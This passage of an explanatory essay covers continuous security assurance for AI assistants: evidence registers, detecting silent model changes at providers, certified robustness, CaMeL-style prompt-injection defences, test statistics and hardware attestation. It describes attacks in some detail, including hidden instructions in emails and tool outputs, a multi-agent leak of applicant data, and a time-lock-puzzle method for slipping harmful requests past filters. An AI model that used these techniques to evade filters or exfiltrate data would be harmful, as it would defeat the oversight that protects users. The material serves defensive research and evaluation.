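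Even active monitoring is not enough. DNV's *AssuranceOps* points out that a team can reliably release and monitor a model without knowing which of its claims still hold after the latest update. The gap is real, although DNV sells assurance and so has an interest in finding it.

### From three-year approvals to ongoing authorisation

Continuous security monitoring is older than language models. US federal policy used to require a senior official to reapprove each agency's computer systems every three years or after a significant change. In 2011, NIST published a guide to monitoring systems continuously, Special Publication 800-137 (Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues). NIST's glossary defines *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. According to a note in the entry,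 "continuous" means often enough to support those decisions.

*Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) explained how agencies could drop the three-year cycle. The system first needs a complete review of its security controls, and the agency needs a working monitoring programme. The official then regularly looks at current evidence and decides whether the system may keep running. In the paper's example, the official does this weekly for systems where a failure would do the most harm and monthly for those where it would do the least.

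Some events call for an immediate review regardless of the schedule, such as significant changes to the system, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, or new information about threats. If an event pushes the risk above what the agency tolerates, the official may order a full reauthorisation, which can mean repeating the entire initial review.

An official who approves an automated report every week may pay it less attention than one who reads a thick file every three years. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring someone independent to produce or analyse the information for all but low-impact systems. A bigger problem for AI is that the scheme relies on automation. Software can easily check whether an account has the right permissions, but somebody has to attack a model to learn whether it resists hostile emails.

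### Safety cases that change with the system

Safety engineers faced the same problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which links any claim, including one about security, to its evidence and assumptions. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) uses an aviation example to propose safety cases that engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life.

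This went against the traditional view, described in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument was invalid to begin with if it has to be updated after the system enters operation. That view is partly right, because a company that rewrites its argument after every break-in is only explaining what has already happened. But an argument can be sound for one version of a system and fail for the next even if nobody made a mistake.

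*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers of the most capable models should update their safety cases after deployment. Later work gives partial answers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme. It recommends that a safety case used in operation define at least the events that trigger a reassessment, such as model updates or new threat intelligence, and the conditions under which the case no longer holds.

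The simplest such condition is a date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example in which the main claim covers the system and its updates for three months. A time limit is crude, but the claim expires even if everyone forgets about it.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a finer-grained method for autonomous systems. After a change, software traces which parts of the argument are affected and marks each part as valid, invalid or uncertain. It then plans how to get the missing evidence, whether by proof, simulation or manual review. Somebody has to build and maintain the links that this tracing relies on, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) cautions that AI systems may change too fast for people to maintain assurance cases by hand.

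### Four activities and a register

If every change voided all the evidence, an operator who corrected a typing error in an assistant's instructions would have to repeat every test. Most operators would soon stop correcting errors or stop testing. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for evaluating AI systems published in November, avoids this by dividing continuous assurance into four activities:

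- Calendar review takes place when evidence or an approval reaches its end date, and establishes whether both are still current.
- Continuous monitoring means automated checks of chosen signals, at intervals from near-constant to monthly. It shows whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold, but not whether the safeguards work.
- Scheduled challenge means causing trouble on purpose, monthly to yearly, with drills and forced failures. It shows whether the safeguards and monitors still work.
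- Event-triggered reassessment follows a change to a component, an incident, a near miss or an expansion of the system's authority. It establishes whether specific evidence still holds.

Only the monitoring is close to continuous. If it detects no attacks for a month, an operator who relies on it alone cannot tell whether there were none or the monitor was broken.

A register of evidence connects the four activities. Each entry records a claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration tested, an owner, a review date and the components on which the result depends. The operator rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, a default table gives the effect on the evidence:

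| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the old result can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but cannot support new decisions. "Invalid" means the claim returns to "unresolved", which never counts as safe. If the approval relied on evidence now marked "retest" or "invalid", the responsible person must also review the approval.

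The rules don't yet account for small changes adding up. Fifty individually harmless edits can turn one set of instructions into another, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

Srivastava labels both the register and the scheme of four activities as proposed extensions, describes the table and the intervals as illustrative defaults, and states that nobody has empirically validated any part of the method. The worked example, a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, uses invented numbers. Limited empirical validation is common in the field. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how to monitor, audit and document machine-learning systems in use, and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

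### One year of a customer-service assistant

Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can request refunds. In January, the shop has good evidence for four claims:

- Refund limit: the payment service refuses any refund above $100, whatever the model requests.
- Own records: the assistant can read only the records of the customer who is logged in.
- Hidden instructions: an attacker who hides instructions in text the assistant reads gets a wrongful refund request in fewer than one attempt in 100.
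- Alerts: staff receive a warning within ten minutes of a burst of refused refunds.

The evidence about hidden instructions is that 299 independent attacks all failed. If the true success rate were one in 100, the chance of all 299 failing would be just under 5 per cent (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

During the year, six things happen that could void some of the evidence:

| Month | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
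| February | The shop rewords one sentence in the instructions | Someone reviews the evidence on hidden instructions, and everything survives |
| April | The shop adopts a new version of the model | Hidden instructions needs new tests |
| June | The assistant starts searching public product reviews | Hidden instructions needs new tests, because strangers have a new way to reach the model |
| July | The assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses | Hidden instructions needs new tests, and the shop needs a new claim about diverted parcels |
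| September | Telephone staff start using the assistant, and its account can now read every customer's records | Own records is false |
| November | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions | Hidden instructions needs new tests |

Apart from scheduled drills and tests of the new delivery tool, the shop needs five new sets of tests. Four are for the claim about hidden instructions, and one is for the claim about own records, which the shop can test once it has built a new restriction. Rerunning the tests for all four claims after each of the six changes would take 24 sets.

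The refund limit holds all year because the payment service enforces it and nothing the model writes can raise it. The claim about hidden instructions depends on how the model behaves, which almost any change can affect. An auditor who came only in January could have approved that claim in good faith, but its evidence would have expired in April.

In Srivastava's stricter example, a major change to the model voids the evidence that a server-side check blocks excessive refunds, even though the check is supposed to work regardless of what the model produces. This seems overcautious if the testers sent requests for excessive refunds straight to the check. A new model might send a request in a format that nobody tried, but the original tests should include odd formats for that reason.

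The savings depend on the shop knowing which parts of its system depend on which others. Suppose the alert software recognises refused refunds by a phrase that the old model happened to write in the log. April's new model uses a different phrase, so the alerts stop, but the register shows nothing wrong. The shop would find out at the next drill or after a real attack.

Many organisations have no list of dependencies. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that non-engineers had built in the legal department of a major aerospace company. It was handling sensitive work, and when somebody asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, nobody knew.

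Levy and Berger propose a dependency map and a "readiness contract", a set of checks that run on a schedule and after changes. Their prototype marks anything it cannot inspect as unknown instead of assuming it is fine. It gave the expected verdict in six scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves. The contract mainly covers reliability. It checks that an agent still has the permissions it needs, but a security team must also check that the agent hasn't gained permissions it doesn't need.

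### Checking whether the provider has changed the model

The shop knew about its new model in April, but a company that rents a model through a provider's API, the interface through which its software sends requests, may not know when the model changes. Providers retrain models, compress them to save money and change the software that runs them, often without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on three occasions. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

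A customer cannot inspect the provider's servers but can compare the model's answers with earlier ones. A single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, because outputs vary from run to run. The customer collects many answers when the model is assessed and again later, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with the text of the answers. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real alteration) of 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model. All 31 offered Llama models, whose parameters Meta publishes, but the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's versions.

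Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The customer sends the single letter "x" and records these numbers for the first token of the reply. They fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests together in varying batches, so the comparison needs a statistical test:

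1. Collect N replies at the time of the assessment and N replies later.
2. For each token, average its log probability in each group and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is S.
3. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups, compute S again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real one. If this almost never happens, something has changed.

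Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the same statistic S, with a strict threshold, to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to model APIs, 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned them.

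In a 2026 study, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely token, an ordinary prompt nearly always gives the same first token, even after a small change to the model. With a tied prompt, tiny fluctuations make the reply alternate between the two tokens. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the customer then sees only one of them.

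When two tokens are equally likely, three samples will still all match a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25), so the method averages over five prompts with three samples each. In a 23-day live trial on 53 endpoints, the team counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them. The provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

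A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it can send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test was often poor at detecting compressed models, and that differences in serving software could produce false results. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest differences. It first adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature, then counts the individual answers that remain implausible for the advertised model.

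With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest endpoints. When one request in ten went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it never detected the substitution in one setting, where the developer itself served the previous release of the same model, which is about the most tempting swap for a provider. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it cannot check a model whose parameters are secret.

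The problem is worse among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread substitution among those it audited, including a service sold as GPT-5 that appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares models that use tools by which tools they choose in set situations, rather than by how they word their answers. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the paper's evaluation. Tool choice is also closer to what the shop cares about, since a wrongful refund begins with a tool call.

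None of these tests measures security. A changed model may resist attacks better than the old one, and a change to a filter that checks finished answers may not affect the first token. Detecting a change is therefore a reason to reassess the claims that depend on the model, but the provider may have changed something even if the tests detect nothing.

### A system that never changes

Now suppose the shop freezes everything in January, running its own copy of the model with the same instructions, documents, tools and users all year. The attack published in November still voids the evidence about hidden instructions. The 299 failed attacks were drawn only from methods the testers knew in January, so they put no limit on the success rate of any other method. If the new method works half the time, it would have worked half the time in January too.

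Whether the claim was false all along depends on its threat model. If it covers anyone who can put text in front of the assistant, it was false in January, and the traditional view of safety arguments is right in this case. If it covers only the methods known in January, it is still true in November but no longer protects anybody. The broader claim is more useful, if the shop dates its evidence and admits it was always incomplete.

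An operator who tracks only changes to the system would miss this case. Srivastava's register makes this mistake easy, because its list of component types runs from the model to the monitoring configuration but doesn't include attackers. Operators can add their own triggers, and Srivastava acknowledges that adaptive adversaries can invalidate evidence. The 2014 guidance by Dempsey, Ross and Stine is clearer, because it puts new threat information first in its list of events that require an immediate review.

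The operator can easily repair the register by treating the collection of attacks used in testing as another component, with its own version number. A new attack method then counts as a major change to that component, and the evidence about hidden instructions expires because it critically depends on the collection. The evidence for the refund limit doesn't depend on it, so it remains valid. A newly discovered flaw in the payment service's software would invalidate the evidence for the refund limit but not the evidence about hidden instructions.

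### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a new approval before every update would discourage improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service.

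The shop could write such a plan for model updates. It might allow a new version from the same provider if it passes the tests for hidden instructions, the assistant's permissions stay the same, and the shop can switch back within an hour. Then the person who approved the assistant in January wouldn't need to approve it again in April.

Plans like this suit medicine better than security, because security involves attackers who can read the test protocol and look for something it left out. A plan approved in January cannot list an attack published in November. It should therefore specify how the testers will choose their attacks at each update, for example by requiring them to include every relevant method published since the last test. That leaves more to the testers' judgement, so whoever approves the plan has to trust them more.

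Some changes are too large for any plan to cover. Dempsey, Ross and Stine call a change significant if it is likely to affect the system's security, and let each organisation decide which changes qualify. Nearly every model update is significant by this standard, so it doesn't help us decide when an old system has become a new one.

It is more useful to ask whether the old claims still describe the system. After the April update, they still described it, and the shop needed new evidence for only one of them. In September, the assistant gained a new group of users and access to every customer's records, so both the threat model and the claim about records were out of date. The shop should treat the result as a new system and review it from the beginning, even though the model didn't change. An operator saves money by calling every change an update, so it should decide what counts as a new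 system before anyone proposes a change.

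## What "verifiably secure" can mean

Evidence can be completely up to date and still show very little. Joshua Greene's question about the Asilomar wording, whether "verifiably" means a proof or something weaker, has at least four answers in current practice:

| Kind of verification | What it can show | Who can check it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the model | No input change within stated limits alters the model's answer | Anyone who can follow the proof and query the model | Real attacks stay within those limits |
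| Guarantee by design | Hostile text cannot trigger certain actions | Anyone who can read the software and its policies | The software is correct and the user's own request is honest |
| Statistics | Failures are rarer than some bound, at a stated confidence | Anyone who trusts how the testers chose their trials | Future inputs resemble the tested ones |
| Attestation and audit | A particular model is running, or a company does what it claims | A distant customer, or an auditor on the public's behalf | The chip maker or the auditor is competent and honest |

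A vendor can use the word truthfully in one of these senses while the customer understands another.

### A proof about an image classifier

The clearest example of a proof about a large neural network concerns images. An attacker can often change a photo so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier gives the wrong answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier f into a new one, g, whose answer provably resists small changes:

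1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Let f classify all the copies.
3. Give the most common class as g's answer.

If there are only two classes and f gives the winning class for a noisy copy with probability p, no change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter g's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

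The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot behave completely differently on them. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst f with that p. This f separates the two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other f with the same p does at least as well.

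This result is strong because it assumes nothing about how f works and covers attacks nobody has invented yet. But it guarantees only that g's answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. The defender also can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, and instead estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error.

The guarantee also holds for fewer images as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49 per cent of images, compared with 12 per cent for a radius of 3.0. The added noise reduces ordinary accuracy too, to 67 per cent and 44 per cent respectively. A change of size 1.0 can alter a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, so a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 5 levels in each.

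### Why a radius says little about language

A radius is a sensible way to describe an attack on images because a small change in brightness almost never alters what a photo shows. It suits text less well, since deleting the word "not" reverses an instruction, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged. For the email assistant, a radius can't be measured at all, because the attacker writes the whole email and there is no original to compare it with.

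Researchers have tried counting edits instead. SmoothLLM, the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that the certificate assumes an attack always fails once k characters have changed, which is rarely true. In the paper's experiments, attack success fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This assumption is more realistic, but somebody has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the certificate loses much of the appeal of a proof, which is that it doesn't depend on what attackers have thought of so far.

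*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) measures an attack by the number of tokens it edits. The method gives a classifier many random selections of k tokens from the N meaningful tokens in a prompt, then takes a vote across the results. If an attacker has edited R of the N tokens, the chance that a selection contains no edited tokens is C(N−R, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

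Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each selection contains ten. If six tokens are edited, 52 per cent of selections are clean, meaning they contain no edited tokens, so the majority vote will be correct if the classifier judges every clean selection correctly. With seven edited tokens, only 47 per cent are clean and the guarantee no longer holds. Larger selections weaken the guarantee, since a single edited token appears in half of all 50-token selections. But ten tokens out of a hundred are a poor basis for deciding whether a request is harmful. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and searches for the best selection size, k, by trial.

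These certificates cover a handful of edits to a prompt. An email that a stranger composed from scratch is far outside them.

### Why some models defeat every fast filter

Proofs can also show that a kind of security is impossible. Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, any filter much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts.

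Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. The classic version requires squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Nobody knows a way to skip steps without knowing the primes. The attack then goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that takes longer to open than the filter can spend on a prompt.
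2. The sealed puzzle looks like random bits. A text generator normally picks each word partly at random, so the attacker lets the puzzle's bits make those choices while generating a harmless-looking prompt.
3. The filter has no efficient way to distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. It must let both through or block both.
4. The model recovers the bits from the wording, takes the time to open the puzzle, and answers the request inside.

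Ball and colleagues prove several variants. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can detect the attacker's prompts, even if it has much more time than the model. The same holds if the attacker uses the model's public key. Checking the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers.

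Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems show only that this is true of some models, and they concede that their constructions are contrived. An ordinary model doesn't search a prompt's word choices for hidden puzzles, so an attacker would have to explain the trick to it in words that the filter can also read. The result therefore refutes a vendor's claim that a filter can secure every model, but not a vendor's report of how well a filter protects a particular model.

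Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million using a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case. Their warning is fair, especially for a company that rents a model it cannot inspect.

### Do the proofs survive the autumn of 2026?

The filtering theorems hold only if certain computational problems are hard, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems showed that several problems are easier than experts had believed. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

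The filtering theorems do not rely on that hypothesis. They require problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, and a method can be faster than exponential but still too slow to be practical. According to Voss, Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is faster than brute force only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, stresses that it doesn't apply to the puzzles now in general use. But Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that led the US National Security Agency to urge everyone to move to post-quantum encryption. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall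 Street Journal report that these findings concerned previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. Government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and Zvi considers it an overstatement to say that encryption has been "cracked".

The consequences differ for each version of the theorem:

- The shared-key version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. None of the published results affects this assumption.
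- The public-key version needs at least one sound method of public-key encryption. Breaking a particular method doesn't refute it, though each break leaves fewer candidates.
- The main version needs time-lock puzzles. Anyone who could quickly factor the large number in the classic puzzle could open it almost immediately. If the unpublished weaknesses include fast factoring, this version would need a different puzzle.

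No publicly known result has broken the assumptions, but the main theorem is the most vulnerable. A practical proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, would break all three. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, note that such a result would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. It would also improve the prospects for filters, but that would be little help to an operator facing those wider risks.

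### Security by design: CaMeL

A designer can instead assume that a model will sometimes follow a hostile email, and arrange the surrounding software so that this does little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

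1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the privileged model cannot see it.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its reply must have the form of an email address.
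4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. It sends the reminder if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise asks the user for approval.

Willison proposed the division into two models in 2023. It prevents a hostile email from adding actions, because the program is finished before either model reads the email. But the email can still supply the attacker's address in place of Bob's, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies.

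*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text cannot change which actions an agent may take, or in what order. Data-flow security means that untrusted text cannot corrupt the details of those actions, such as the recipient of a message. CaMeL's structure provides control-flow integrity however the attacker words the email. Data-flow security depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain.

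Agents complete fewer of their tasks under CaMeL. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets a few attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies switched off and 18 of 48 with them on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 per cent. The results vary this much because the testers used different models, policies and adaptations of the software, so a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion doesn't mean much.

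CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

Better models may be able to complete some of the lost tasks. The privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it, and models that are better at programming do this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Other tasks conflict with the defence itself. If a user says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", a program written in advance can't follow the email's instructions while also ignoring them, as the defence requires.

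### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL would have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's browser test, because nothing in a request for an out-of-office reply calls for a message to the chief executive. It does much less in other cases:

- It doesn't ensure that text is true. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or leave out the one message that matters. Tallam and Miller add that a summary can pass an attacker's instruction on to a person, who may follow it.
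- It trusts the user's request. If someone tricks an employee into pasting a hostile prompt, the privileged model will plan accordingly.
- It cannot judge an instruction that the user has told it to follow. Garby and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must read a file and pay the bill in it. An attacker who replaces the file gets paid, unless a policy forbids all such payments. The same kind of case appears in the results of several independent defences.
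- The attacker may be able to choose between actions that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement without departing from the plan.

CaMeL would help against EchoLeak only if CaMeL's designers treated displaying a picture as an action that needs a policy.

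CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark if the balance turns out to be low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL still treats the mark as public. An email that depends on the mark then reveals something about the secret balance. Garby and colleagues found this leak. They also found that an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time through the loop that retries failed programs. An outsider would still need to get the privileged model to write a suitable program, which is hard. But CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks, and its creators called formal proof a crucial direction for further work.

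### From one agent to many

Even a perfect interpreter would not secure a group of agents that talk to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a Slack user. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, both without changing their plans. The second agent passed the summary to the third in its request. The third agent's privileged model treats requests as trusted, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

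Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL.

Other successors deal with the remaining weaknesses separately. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and proved, in the proof checker Lean, that its label tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. Roughly, they proved that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by changing whether the program finishes. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked banking runs, both on the task of paying the bill in a file. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs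 without an attack, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that apply to a whole run. An operator could require, for example, that every payment eventually produces a receipt. Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking, and kept up to 57 per cent of the strongest models' performance.

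All of these systems make agents less flexible in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for an email assistant with a known job, but customers who want an assistant that can do anything are harder to persuade.

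### What zero failures can show

In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks, as did multi-CaMeL. But for GPT-5.5, that score was the only evidence that it was secure.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, there would be no failures less than one time in twenty. So when a system passes all n trials, statisticians say that its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

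If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million requests. To support the claim that an outsider succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. That many trials is practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but not when each trial requires an expert to spend a day on an attack.

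The formula also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. Ordinary users roughly meet this condition, but attackers look for the rare input that makes the system fail, as with the dosing assistant. An attacker can adjust each email based on the last response until one works, then send it to every customer. Every one of these attacks succeeds, even though the bound of 3 in 10,000 was correct for the tested emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have broken every frontier model tested.

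Testers can themselves break the independence assumption, because ten thousand rewordings of the same attack are much closer to one trial than to 10,000. Garby and colleagues handled this well in the harder part of their evaluation. They ran 47 combinations of task and attack three times each, and with two of their three models the agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs. Treating the runs as independent would have implied that the agent resists at least about 98 per cent of such attacks. They counted only the 47 combinations, and so claimed at least 92.4 per cent.

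Statistics work better if the tester defines the attacker as a procedure, such as a particular attack program that gets 500 attempts per run and starts each run afresh. Each run is then one trial, and 300 clean runs show that this attacker succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Readers know which attacker the figure describes, though a cleverer one may do better. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, so the samples are independent.

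### Which model is running

Good test results help a customer only if the tested model is the one that answers. Comparing replies can reveal a substitution, but secure hardware can provide stronger evidence through remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When a server loads a model into a protected area of memory, the chip, or software that the chip has already checked, computes a fingerprint of the program and the parameter file.
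3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old signature.
4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the model the testers examined.

This can show that a genuine chip loaded exactly that file, but not that the file is safe, since a model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint. It doesn't cover retrieved documents, tool permissions or filters outside the protected area. A provider could also attest one server and answer from another, unless the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. The guarantee depends on the manufacturer, the chip's key staying secret and the signature method, so the recent news about encryption matters here too.

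Auditors can use the same hardware to test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer their tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips. The trial used only small systems that were not deployed.

### Four levels of audit

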